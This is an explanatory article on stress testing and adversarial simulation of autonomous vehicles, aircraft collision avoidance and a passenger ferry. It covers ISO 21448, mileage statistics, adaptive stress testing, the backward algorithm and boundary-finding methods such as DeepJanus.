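# Stress testing autonomous systems and learning from their failures in operation

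## What is a resilience limit, and why must it be searched for?

Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, drones, self-steering ships and software agents, act for long stretches without a person directing each step. They fail rarely, and often in conditions that nobody thought to test. In stress testing, testers search for those conditions by deliberately making the surroundings harder until the system degrades or fails. Engineers also go through records of real use to find what went wrong, repair it and test again. Both practices help to locate a system's resilience limit, the point beyond which it no longer absorbs a disturbance or recovers from it.

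### A car cuts in

Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, show how engineers can turn a recorded stretch of traffic into data. In their example, a driverless car is following another vehicle at a steady speed in the right-hand lane of a motorway when a third vehicle overtakes on the left, moves into the gap and slows down. The researchers first label each vehicle's action along the road and its action across the road at every moment. They then fit curves to the vehicles' positions over time, because the labels don't include speeds or distances, and it is hard to judge how dangerous the manoeuvre was without them.

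The result is a *scenario*, a description of a situation over time that includes the starting state and the behaviour of everything around the car. The *system under test* is the car, including its software and sensors, and any person who helps it from a control room. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, also covers remote assistance when it can lead to a hazard.

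The *operational design domain* is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker intends the car to operate. For this car, it might be motorways in dry weather at up to 130 km/h. A tester who stages the cut-in on snow is testing mainly whether the car detects that it is outside the domain.

A *disturbance* is anything the tester varies to make the scenario harder. For example, the tester can make the third vehicle leave a smaller gap or brake more sharply, or add noise to the radar signal. A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as typical disturbances. It adds that the tester usually has to find a sequence of disturbances, because the car keeps acting as the scene unfolds, and that this is much harder than finding a single disturbance.

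Testers also decide in advance which outcome counts as unacceptable, called the *failure event*. Here it is a collision with the vehicle that cut in. The situation is distinct from how the car behaves in it. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian about to step out between parked cars, where the scenario becomes hazardous only if the automated vehicle behaves hazardously, and a collision is the event that may follow. The same cut-in can therefore be dangerous for a car that brakes late but harmless for one that had already dropped back.

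### Robustness and resilience

A system is robust if it maintains its performance under disturbance, and resilient if it degrades safely and recovers when its performance drops. Engineers can build one property without the other. One car might keep its lane perfectly as rain gets heavier and then lose it altogether, while another slows down at the first drizzle but always stops somewhere safe.

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) specifies a motorway planner with some robustness and some resilience (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality"). Every 50 milliseconds, the planner receives estimates of road friction and side wind, each with a stated maximum error. It must produce a path the car can follow without its tyres slipping, even at the worst friction within that error. This makes the planner robust, but only to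 errors within the limits its designers specified. In an emergency, it may give up passenger comfort and break some traffic rules, for example by driving between two lanes, but it may not relax the constraints that prevent collisions. If its inputs become unreliable, the vehicle hands control to the driver or, at levels of automation that don't require a driver to be ready, brings itself to a safe state. These fallbacks are forms of resilience, but they are only a specification, and tests must still establish whether a real car carries them out in time.

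A single number usually can't describe the limit for the whole car. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise a driving model tolerates and found that a single threshold safe for all six of its scenarios was stricter than necessary for four of them. It proposes a separate noise threshold for each scenario. It also proposes a cap on the share of severe outcomes, because two kinds of noise can produce the same average error in the car's path while one of them causes far worse failures. Six scenarios are too few to show how widely limits vary in traffic, but they give reason to doubt a single figure for how much noise a car tolerates.

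Testers look for a limit in two ways. A *stress test* makes conditions harder, often along a scale fixed beforehand. The crash-avoidance protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, does something similar, with a standard range of controlled tests, an extended range with altered speeds, and a "robustness layer" that adds further complexity and variation. An *adversarial test* is a stress test in which a person or an algorithm chooses the disturbances to cause a failure event. In the motorway case, a plain stress test might shorten the gap by a metre at a time. An adversary that saw the car react late when the other vehicle braked halfway through its lane change would try more tests with that kind of braking.

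Most adversarial testing takes place in simulators, where a search algorithm chooses the tests. Corso, Moss and colleagues give two reasons in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*: autonomous systems are often too complex for a mathematical proof of safety, and real-world tests can be too dangerous during development. The simulator lets a tester treat the system as a black box, observing its behavior without knowing how it works inside.

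### How much ordinary driving can prove

A simpler plan would be to drive the car a long way and count the crashes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far it would have to drive. Their benchmark was the 2013 death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Let r be the probability of a fatal failure in any one mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then (1 − r)^n. If the true rate were r or worse, a long run without a death would be a stroke of luck, and the longer the run, the less likely the luck. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below r needs a run so long that luck of this kind would occur at most 5 times in 100:

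(1 − r)^n = 0.05, and so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r).

When r is very small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, and the formula becomes

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r.

With r = 1.09 / 100,000,000, this gives 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

This case requires the fewest miles because it allows for no deaths. By the same reasoning, one death during the run raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would have to drive some 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take more than 11 billion miles. The human death rate used as the benchmark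 also changes over time. In 1994 the American rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. More common events require far less driving, and for reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

On the same assumptions, a larger fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks. But the cars would be driving those miles on public roads after their release, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to release them.

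One objection is that the calculation starts from total ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on the System Safety mailing list, argues that nobody builds a car without precautions that justify some confidence before the first mile, and that the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. The correction is fair but limited, because the post also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on what the developer could justify beforehand.

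The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, find an equivalent assumption in the standard's worked example, an emergency brake that might brake without cause. The example's benchmark is the average distance human drivers cover between rear-end collisions, which is short enough to make a road test conceivable. They note that for higher levels of automation, the same derivation produces a distance too long to drive feasibly. They reviewed the proposed ways of reducing the distance and found that all have shortcomings and none can completely replace road driving.

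Betschinske and colleagues also distinguish the average risk that a technology poses to society from the risk in a single scenario. Counting miles measures the average risk. A fleet could complete its 275 million miles and meet the worst combination of gap, braking and glare only a handful of times, or never. Its engineers would still not know the gap at which the car can no longer cope, so they have to search for it.

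### What a software change does to the evidence

The derivation assumes that r is constant over all n miles. A new software release may change r, and the miles the old version drove are then evidence about a different system. How much of that evidence still applies depends on how much the change affects the car's behaviour, which is seldom obvious from the change itself. For example, a change that makes the car brake earlier for vehicles cutting in may also make it brake for vehicles that would have stayed in their lane.

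Suppose a developer issues a release every six weeks and counts only the miles driven since the last one. The 100-car fleet covers about 2.5 million miles in that time. If nobody dies, the formula gives 95% confidence that the death rate is below about 119 per 100 million miles, more than a hundred times the human rate. Discarding all the earlier miles is too strict for most releases, though counting all of them would overstate the evidence, and *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions later work on carrying confidence across a change in the car or in its use. Kalra and Paddock expected that statistically verifying each change in performance would take many millions of miles. A developer who repairs faults quickly therefore has little direct evidence about whichever version is on the road.

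### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car is broken. For instance, the car may misperceive its surroundings, or an algorithm may not be robust to variations in sensor input. The conditions in a scenario that set off such a hazard are called its *triggering conditions*.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour:

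| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Suppose the car fails when a vehicle cuts in and brakes against a low sun, and no one has noticed. This scenario is in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 when a tester finds it, and to Area 1 when engineers have changed the car so that it copes. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress in their account of the standard that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk. A developer could move a hundred very rare scenarios out of Area 3 and still leave one there that occurs every week.

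Adversarial testing shrinks Area 3 by discovering scenarios in it, but it can find only those that the tester's model can express. The rest are discovered only in operation. For example, if the simulated vehicle can vary its speed, gap and braking but never carries a load, no algorithm will find the failure that begins with a ladder sliding off its roof.

Nobody knows how large the remainder is. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, points out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that if triggering events have a heavy tail, meaning that a large share of the danger comes from many different events that are each very rare, finding enough of them before release may cost more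 than any developer can afford. All the evidence about known hazards could look good while many of these rare events remain unfound.

For this reason, the 2022 edition of the standard added a clause on the operation phase. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that before releasing the vehicles, the developer must define a process for monitoring them in use. On-board recorders can capture scenarios in which the car made an emergency manoeuvre or the driver unexpectedly took over. Monitoring also catches changes, such as a new traffic rule, that invalidate the developer's assumptions about known scenarios.

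### The cycle

Testing and operation feed the same routine, which has five steps.

1. Provoke or observe a failure. A search in a simulator finds that the car hits a vehicle that cuts in and brakes against a low sun, or a car in service has a near miss and stores the recording.
2. Describe it. Engineers write the event down as a scenario, with speeds, gaps and timing exact enough for a simulator to replay.
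3. Change the system. They can modify the software or a sensor. ISO also lists restrictions on the function, such as keeping it off when the sun is low, and handing authority over to the driver.
4. Test the change. The new version has to pass the original scenario and variations on it, and it must still cope with the scenarios that the old version handled.
5. Watch it in use. The first global rules for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, make this step a duty: as WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports, manufacturers must monitor performance continuously after deployment, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. A failure in those records returns the engineers to the first step.

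## How does an algorithm find failures in a simulator?

A search in a simulator begins with a scenario and a list of disturbances that the tester allows. For the motorway cut-in, the list might contain the other vehicle's acceleration and the error in the radar reading, both of which can change every tenth of a second. The full sequence of values over a run is called a *disturbance trajectory*. The simulator runs the scenario with these disturbances and records what the car does.

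A tester could draw trajectories at random and wait for a crash. In a mature system, failures are so rare that almost every run would end well, so search algorithms use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks for them:

- *Falsification* looks for any disturbance trajectory that makes the system break a stated requirement.
- *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failure with the highest probability, given a model of how often each disturbance occurs.
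- *Failure probability estimation* calculates how often the system will fail under that model.

Estimating the probability of failure requires an additional method, such as importance sampling, which samples failures more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. The other two tasks only require a search that finds failures.

### Falsification

The tester first has to state the requirement precisely enough for a program to check it. Most testers use temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. These statements combine inequalities, such as "the distance is at least 2 metres", with operators such as *always*, *eventually* and *until*, which specify when the inequalities must hold. In one example from Corso and colleagues, a vehicle must eventually come within 10 feet of its goal, in at most 100 seconds. In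 another, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

A program could now mark each run as a pass or a fail, but a long list of passes gives a search nothing to work with. The *robustness score* measures how close each run came to breaking the requirement. For "always keep at least 2 metres", the program subtracts 2 from the distance at every moment and takes the smallest result:

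score = minimum over time of (distance − 2).

Suppose the minimum allowed distance is 2 metres, and in one run the distances at successive seconds are 12, 7, 4, 2.6 and 5 metres. The score is the smallest margin above that minimum, 0.6, so the car narrowly passes. In a second run the distance never drops below 8 metres, and the score is 6. In a third run it falls to 1.5 metres, for a score of −0.5, and any score below zero is a violation. The first two runs both pass, but the first has the lower score, which is a reason to look for a failure near it.

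An optimiser then tries to lower the score. The tester treats the system as a black box, so the optimiser can't calculate which change to the disturbances would lower the score most. It has to try changes and compare the scores. One common method, simulated annealing, makes a random change to the current trajectory and runs the simulator again. If the score falls, the method keeps the change. If the score rises by Δ, it still keeps the change with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is a setting that the program adjusts during the search. With β = 2, it would accept a change that adds 0.5 to the score about 37% of the time.

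Accepting some bad changes helps the search escape dead ends. Late braking by the other vehicle might reduce the distance to only 2.6 metres, while earlier braking combined with a radar error would cause a crash. The search may have to pass through safer-looking runs to get from the first case to the second. Evolutionary algorithms address the same problem by keeping a population of trajectories, combining the lowest-scoring ones and altering some at random.

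The score can hide the effect of a quantity that matters. For the two aircraft, the score is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100), since either separation is enough for safety. If they are at the same altitude and 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the score is 2,500. Moving one of them up by 50 feet leaves the score unchanged, so it gives the optimiser no information about the effect of altitude. Corso and colleagues describe several remedies, including rescaling the quantities, which requires knowing their ranges in advance, and scoring each quantity separately.

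Long scenarios are even harder to search, because a single disturbance with ten possible values at each of 50 steps has 10^50 possible trajectories. Some algorithms save computation by storing situations the simulator has already reached and branching out from them, but this requires a simulator that can return to a stored situation.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

Falsification can return a failure of little use to engineers. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains a tester can almost always reach a failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the lane too late to be avoided. Minimising the score alone does not favour common mistakes by other drivers over bizarre ones.

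*Adaptive stress testing* therefore searches for the likeliest path to failure. It treats the search as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step a decision-maker in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and the chances of each new state depend only on the current state and the action. In driving research the decision-maker is often the car. Here it is the adversary, and the car is part of the adversary's surroundings:

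- The state is the condition of the whole simulation, including the system under test.
- The action is the disturbance for the next time step.
- The transition is whatever the simulator does with that disturbance, including the system's response.

The reward has three parts. During the run, the adversary receives the logarithm of the probability of each disturbance it chooses, which penalizes unusual disturbances more. It receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure event. Otherwise, it receives a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failure, such as the closest distance between two vehicles.

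The reward uses the logarithm of each step's probability because reinforcement learning adds rewards, while the probability of a path is the product of its steps' probabilities. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of that product, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the most likely failure.

Take a disturbance with a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The logarithm of its probability density is

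log p(x) = −½ (x/σ)² − constant.

The constant is the same at every step, so it cancels when two paths have the same number of steps. Suppose a car collides after three steps if the radar error is 4σ once and zero otherwise, and also if the error is 2σ at all three steps. The single large error scores −½ × 16 = −8. The three moderate errors score −½ × 4 = −2 each, or −6 in total. The difference is 2, and e² is about 7.4, so the path with three moderate errors is about seven times as likely.

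A third path shows why the adversary needs a bonus for failure. With no errors at all, the car misses the other vehicle by 3 metres:

| Radar errors | Outcome | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 4σ | Collision | −8 | 92 |
| Three of 2σ | Collision | −6 | 94 |
| None | Miss by 3 m | −3 | −3 |

Without a bonus for failure, the uneventful run would score highest. A large bonus ranks every failure above every miss, and the failures are then ranked by likelihood. Until a run fails, the miss distance helps the search by scoring a near miss higher than a wide one. Lee and colleagues give no extra reward for a worse collision.

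The result depends on the disturbance model, which testers build from data or expert judgement. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one step to the next, but real radar errors and gusts of wind often last several seconds. If the model treats one long gust as a series of independent gusts, it will make the failure look much rarer than it is.

### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

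Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. Each run starts at the root and follows existing branches, then adds a new branch and finishes with random disturbances. The algorithm uses the run's total reward to update the estimated value of every branch the run passed through.

At each fork it has to choose between the best branch so far and one it has hardly tried. It picks the branch with the highest value of

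Q + c √(log N / n),

where Q is the branch's estimated reward, N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 100 and the search has visited the fork 100 times. A branch with an estimate of −900 and 60 visits gets about −872, while one with an estimate of −950 and only 4 visits gets about −843. The search tries the second branch, despite its worse estimate, because four runs say little about it.

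Lee and colleagues had to test a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, so they could not save a situation and return to it. Instead, they let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the search can return to any earlier situation by replaying its seeds from the start. Engineers can replay a failure the same way.

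Deep reinforcement learning replaces the search tree with a neural network that takes in the current state, or the history of the run, and outputs the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that disturbances that led to high rewards become more probable. The network doesn't have to store whole trajectories, so it suits long scenarios, though Corso and colleagues warn that training can take many runs and is sometimes brittle. *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, by Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel, cites earlier work on cars approaching a crosswalk in which deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search, and did so more efficiently.

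### Aircraft on a collision course

The most detailed test of the method was on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS, and supplied prototypes to Lee and colleagues. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

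A test of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X used 100 starting positions for pairs of aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of American radar data and chosen because they were likely to lead to a conflict. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction from ACAS X. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, after five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The sensors had no noise. With 2,000 runs per starting position, tree search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. In a separate set of 100 encounters with three aircraft, it found 25 near collisions.

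Given the same computing time on the two-aircraft problem, plain random sampling found no near collisions at any time limit tested, up to about 2,500 seconds, while tree search found more as the limit rose. This is strong evidence that the failures came from the search rather than from an easy set of encounters.

The 18% is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails, because the starting positions were dangerous and an adversary was flying the aircraft. In several of the failures, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the one told to climb was now below the other and climbed towards it. In some of the three-aircraft cases, ACAS X instructed all three to climb at the same rate, and they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. This happened because the aircraft coordinated by exchanging messages in pairs. The developers already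 knew of this problem and were working on it, which suggests that the search finds faults that engineers consider real.

Other failures depended on a pilot suddenly climbing or diving towards passing traffic. Lee and colleagues judged these to be even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the effect of an earlier warning that real pilots receive about nearby traffic. Any such gap in the model also affects a search for the most likely failure, so domain experts still have to review what it finds.

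The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and changed the reward to favour encounters in which one failed and the other did not. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near collision with ACAS X that TCAS avoided. When they swapped the two systems, they found 39 near collisions with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. The difference is consistent with large random simulations, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near collision by between 17% and 54%. Those simulations are better evidence about overall safety, but the paired search showed where ACAS X was weaker. It tends to warn later, which cuts unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

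### A ferry in Trondheim

Vatle and colleagues applied the method to milliAmpere 2, an electric passenger ferry that carried about 1,500 people across a canal in Trondheim, Norway, during a three-week trial in 2022. They tested an earlier version of its navigation system, which follows a fixed route and avoids other vessels only by changing speed. The adversary set the speed and heading of the other vessels once a second and added noise to the ferry's estimates of their positions.

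In most of the first failures, the ferry had stopped and another vessel steered straight into it. These failures were useless because the ferry's collision avoidance had done nothing wrong, yet the reward still counted them as collisions. The researchers changed the definition to count only collisions that happened while the ferry was moving. Some rewards go further and favour failures that the system could have avoided.

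With the new definition, 50,000 simulations in which the search had access to the simulator's state produced 4,493 collisions, and another 50,000 in which it could only choose random seeds produced 4,035. Hiding the state therefore reduced the number of collisions by only about 10%, which is useful to testers who can't access a simulator's internals. The experiment didn't include a comparison with random sampling, so the totals don't show how much the learning contributed. They also don't represent thousands of separate faults, because a search that has found one collision will often return to slight variations of it.

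One collision points to a possible weakness in the ferry, which updated its picture of the surrounding traffic only every four seconds. In a scenario with two other vessels, the ferry planned to speed away from one and pass behind the other. The second vessel turned sharply and blocked the gap, and the ferry collided with it before the next update. Engineers could make the ferry update more often or leave more room, but they would first have to decide whether a real skipper would turn like that. Vatle and colleagues acknowledge that many of the other vessels behaved irrationally. They also conclude that the results increase confidence in the ferry, but that is hard to justify from a count of collisions that an adversary provoked.

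The definition of failure also limits what a search can find. If a stationary object blocks the route, the ferry stops and waits, possibly forever. A passenger would call that a failure, but a search that rewards only collisions would miss it.

### From a cheap simulator to a costly one

An algorithm can run a simple simulator thousands of times, but a detailed one, which generates camera images or laser readings and runs the car's full software, may take several seconds for each step. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) search for failures in the simple simulator first, then use an existing technique, the *backward algorithm*, to adapt those failures to the detailed one.

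Their test scenario has a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian steps into the road. The method works as follows:

1. Adaptive stress testing finds a collision in the cheap simulator.
2. The costly simulator replays the same disturbances, and training starts from a point ten steps before the end of that recording. With so few steps left, the adversary needs to learn very little to cause a collision.
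3. Once it causes one, the starting point moves back four steps. The adversary already knows how to finish from the later point, so it only has to learn the new part.
4. This continues until the adversary can cause a collision from the beginning of the scenario.

The adversary can depart from the recording and often has to, because a collision in one simulator may be a near miss in the other. Some of the original failures are *spurious*, meaning they occur only because the low-fidelity simulator is inaccurate. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without producing a failure, the algorithm discards the recording. Since training begins near the end, where runs are short, the algorithm can reject many spurious failures with little computation.

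Koren and colleagues compared this with running deep reinforcement learning directly in the costly simulator. Each row gives the steps needed to find a first failure:

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Costly steps, backward algorithm | Costly steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
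| No filter for tracking the pedestrian | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| No simulated laser sensor | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The backward algorithm needed between 4.7% and 44.1% as many slow simulator steps as a direct search, but it also needed fast steps. In the tracking case, it used 112,000 fast steps to avoid 26,200 slow ones, so it saves time only if a slow step takes more than about 4.3 times as long as a fast one. Detailed simulators easily meet that condition. In a final trial on DriveSim, a commercial simulator from Nvidia, the method found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds per step. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days.

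Starting with the adversary already trained in the faster simulator further reduced the steps needed in the slower one, to 2,750 in the tracking case. But the researchers also found that this shortcut can fail to find any collision where training from scratch finds one. They recommend trying the shortcut first and training from scratch if it fails.

Even in DriveSim, the evidence covers only one type of scenario and a simple rule-based driver. The comparison gives one result per method, so it doesn't show how much results would vary across repeated runs. Koren and colleagues also note that a detailed simulator may contain failures with no close counterpart in the simpler one, and their method, which starts from the simpler simulator's failures, steers the search away from these. For instance, a fault in how the software reads camera images is unlikely to turn up in a simulator without images.

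### Searches guided by language models

Recent work uses large language models to propose the disturbances. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) pairs a student model with a teacher model in a closed loop to generate scenarios that cause collisions. It cites two related systems for driving, *LLM-Attacker* (2025) and *Seeking to Collide*. *Seeking to Collide* adds retrieval, so its model can look up stored material as it works.

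A language model is trained on many descriptions of traffic, so it may suggest a plausible situation that random changes to speeds and gaps would take a long time to reach. The simulator still determines whether the car collides, so a poor suggestion wastes computing time but doesn't create a false failure. The language model doesn't measure how probable its suggestions are, so a tester who wants the most likely failure still needs a disturbance model to score them.

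Language models are also an alternative to older ways of generating tests. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that generates tasks for a software agent and uses a separate planner to check whether each task is possible. The paper also examines how efficiently language models generate such tasks. The useful comparison for any of these systems is with random sampling given the same computing time, as in Lee and colleagues' work. For a language model, that time should include running the model.

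### When a search finds nothing

Tree search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues state that they can't tell whether a failure was unreachable in these encounters or the algorithm missed it. An empty result can be misleading, since random sampling found no failures in their comparison even though the system had them. Some of the 82 encounters may also contain failures, because tree search was still finding more as its computing time increased.

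A search that finds no failures is better evidence that there are none if it has already found faults that were hard to find. One way to check is to run the search on a system with a known flaw. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a simplified collision-avoidance system for ships that handles threats one at a time, in order of priority, and so can't take account of several ships at once. The search varies the other ships' waypoints to cause a collision. If a search misses a flaw of this kind, finding nothing in another system is only weak evidence that the system has no flaws. Finding the flaw shows that the search can detect that kind, though others may be harder to find.

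Testers can also measure how thoroughly a search has covered the possible disturbances. One measure, *dispersion*, is the radius of the largest region that contains no test. Suppose a tester tries gaps of 5, 10 and 20 metres. The largest untested stretch runs from 10 to 20 metres, so the dispersion is 5 metres, and the tests would miss a fault that occurs only between 13 and 15 metres. A few more tests solve the problem for a single gap, but when a disturbance has 10^50 possible trajectories, no feasible number of runs leaves only small regions untested. Corso and colleagues describe a practical stopping rule, which is to end the search when further runs barely improve coverage. At that point the search has little more to offer, but a different search might still find a failure.

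Only a proof can rule out failures. Formal verification either checks every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the system or proves that none of them violates a given requirement. The guarantee covers only the model, and autonomous systems are often too complex to verify this way.

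## How is the boundary between coping and failing located?

A search such as falsification or adaptive stress testing produces a list of situations in which the car crashed, but it doesn't show how much milder each situation would have to be for the car to cope. A hundred collisions at a gap of 5 metres don't show whether the car would also crash at a gap of 12. To find the limit, engineers also need tests that the car passed. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports that most test generators for driving systems discard the scenarios in which the car succeeds, even though those scenarios may contain unexplored conditions that would challenge it.

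### A boundary for the cut-in

Suppose a vehicle cuts in ahead of the car and then holds a steady speed. The car is closing on it at speed d, takes a time t to react and then brakes at a constant rate b. During the reaction time the gap shrinks by d·t. It shrinks by another d²/(2b) while the brakes remove the closing speed. The car avoids a collision only if the gap at the start was larger than

d·t + d²/(2b).

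At a closing speed of 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the car needs 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 metres to avoid a collision. On a surface that halves the braking, it needs 5 + 16.7 = 21.7 metres.

| Closing speed | Gap needed, braking at 6 m/s² | Gap needed, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.6 m | 6.7 m |
| 10 m/s | 13.3 m | 21.7 m |
| 15 m/s | 26.3 m | 45.0 m |

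Engineers can use such a map to set a speed limit. If drivers cutting in almost always leave at least 15 metres, the car copes with closing speeds up to 10.7 m/s on the better surface and 8.1 m/s on the slippery one. If other traffic doesn't slow down, the car would have to drive about 9.5 km/h slower on slippery roads. If that is impractical, the maker can exclude slippery roads from the operational design domain.

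The map also helps engineers choose what to fix. At 10 m/s on the better surface, reacting a tenth of a second sooner shortens the gap needed by 1 metre, while braking 10% harder shortens it by 0.8 metres. On the slippery surface, the faster reaction still shortens it by 1 metre, but the harder braking shortens it by 1.5 metres.

A real car's boundary rarely follows the formula. The car's reaction time depends on how soon its software recognises the other vehicle, which may vary with the angle and the light. The software may also brake gently at first, or change lane instead. These decisions can produce several separate regions of failure on the map, so engineers have to measure the boundary.

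### Placing tests along the boundary

Testing every combination of gap, speed and surface in a detailed simulator would take too long. *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2018) presents a search method that concentrates tests near the boundary. The method sorts outcomes into *performance modes*, such as completing the mission, returning home early or hitting an obstacle. A boundary is a region where a small change in the scenario moves the system from one mode to another.

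The search depends on a *surrogate model*, a cheap model that predicts the result of an untried test from the results so far. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation that includes this work, sets out the steps:

1. Engineers choose what to vary, over what ranges, and how to score the outcome.
2. The simulator runs a first batch of randomly chosen scenarios.
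3. The program fits the surrogate to the results and uses it to rate a large number of candidate tests.
4. The simulator runs the candidates with the highest ratings. The program refits the surrogate and repeats the process until it has used up its budget of runs.
5. A clustering algorithm groups the results into modes, and the program pairs each test with its nearest neighbour in a different mode.

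One of the surrogates rates a candidate from the completed tests nearest to it. When outcomes fall into categories, the rating is the share of pairs of these neighbours that have different outcomes, multiplied by the candidate's average distance from the neighbours. Suppose the program uses the four nearest tests and scales each variable from 0 to 1. If all four passed, the rating is zero, however far away they are. If two passed and two failed, four of the six possible pairs have different outcomes, and at an average distance of 0.05 the rating is 0.67 × 0.05 = 0.033. If three passed and one failed, three of the six pairs have different outcomes, and at an average distance of 0.1 the rating is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The program would run the third candidate first, because the boundary probably passes nearby and the area is less well explored.

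Clustering then separates failures that have different causes. If the outcomes are yes-or-no scores, each combination of scores is a mode. If the scores are continuous, such as fuel used, an algorithm groups similar values without a preset number of groups. A second algorithm splits each mode into connected regions, so collisions at high closing speed and collisions on a slippery surface may appear as separate areas on the map.

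Mullins tested the search on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to visit several areas, transmit data within a time window and return safely. The developers deliberately gave it poor decision-making so that every kind of outcome would occur. Eighteen quantities varied, including the start time and the positions of obstacles. The baseline was a Sobol sequence, which spreads tests evenly over the whole space, and each method produced about 850,000 valid runs or more. The adaptive search was clearly better than the baseline at finding rare transitions. The share of its boundary tests on the most common boundary was 20% smaller, and the share on each of the others was at least 50% larger. It was only slightly better at locating transitions precisely, with tests about 10% closer to a boundary on average.

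### Pairs that differ in one small respect

If a system passes one test and fails a nearly identical one, the boundary lies between them, and locating it does not require a model of the whole space of tests. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) built DeepJanus, a tool that searches directly for such pairs. They applied it to a neural network that steers a simulated car from camera images.

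The search starts with roads on which the car stays in its lane. It copies each road and shifts one of the points that define the copy's shape, giving a pair of slightly different roads. The simulator scores each drive by the car's smallest margin from the edge of the lane, which is half the lane's width minus the car's distance from the centre. The margin becomes negative when the car leaves the lane.

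DeepJanus then multiplies the two margins. If the car stays 0.5 metres inside the lane on one road and goes 0.1 metres outside it on the other, the product is −0.05, and the negative sign shows that the pair straddles the boundary. Two successes or two failures give a positive product, so moving deep into the region where the car always fails does not help the search. DeepJanus evolves the pairs by changing their roads at random and keeping the better pairs.

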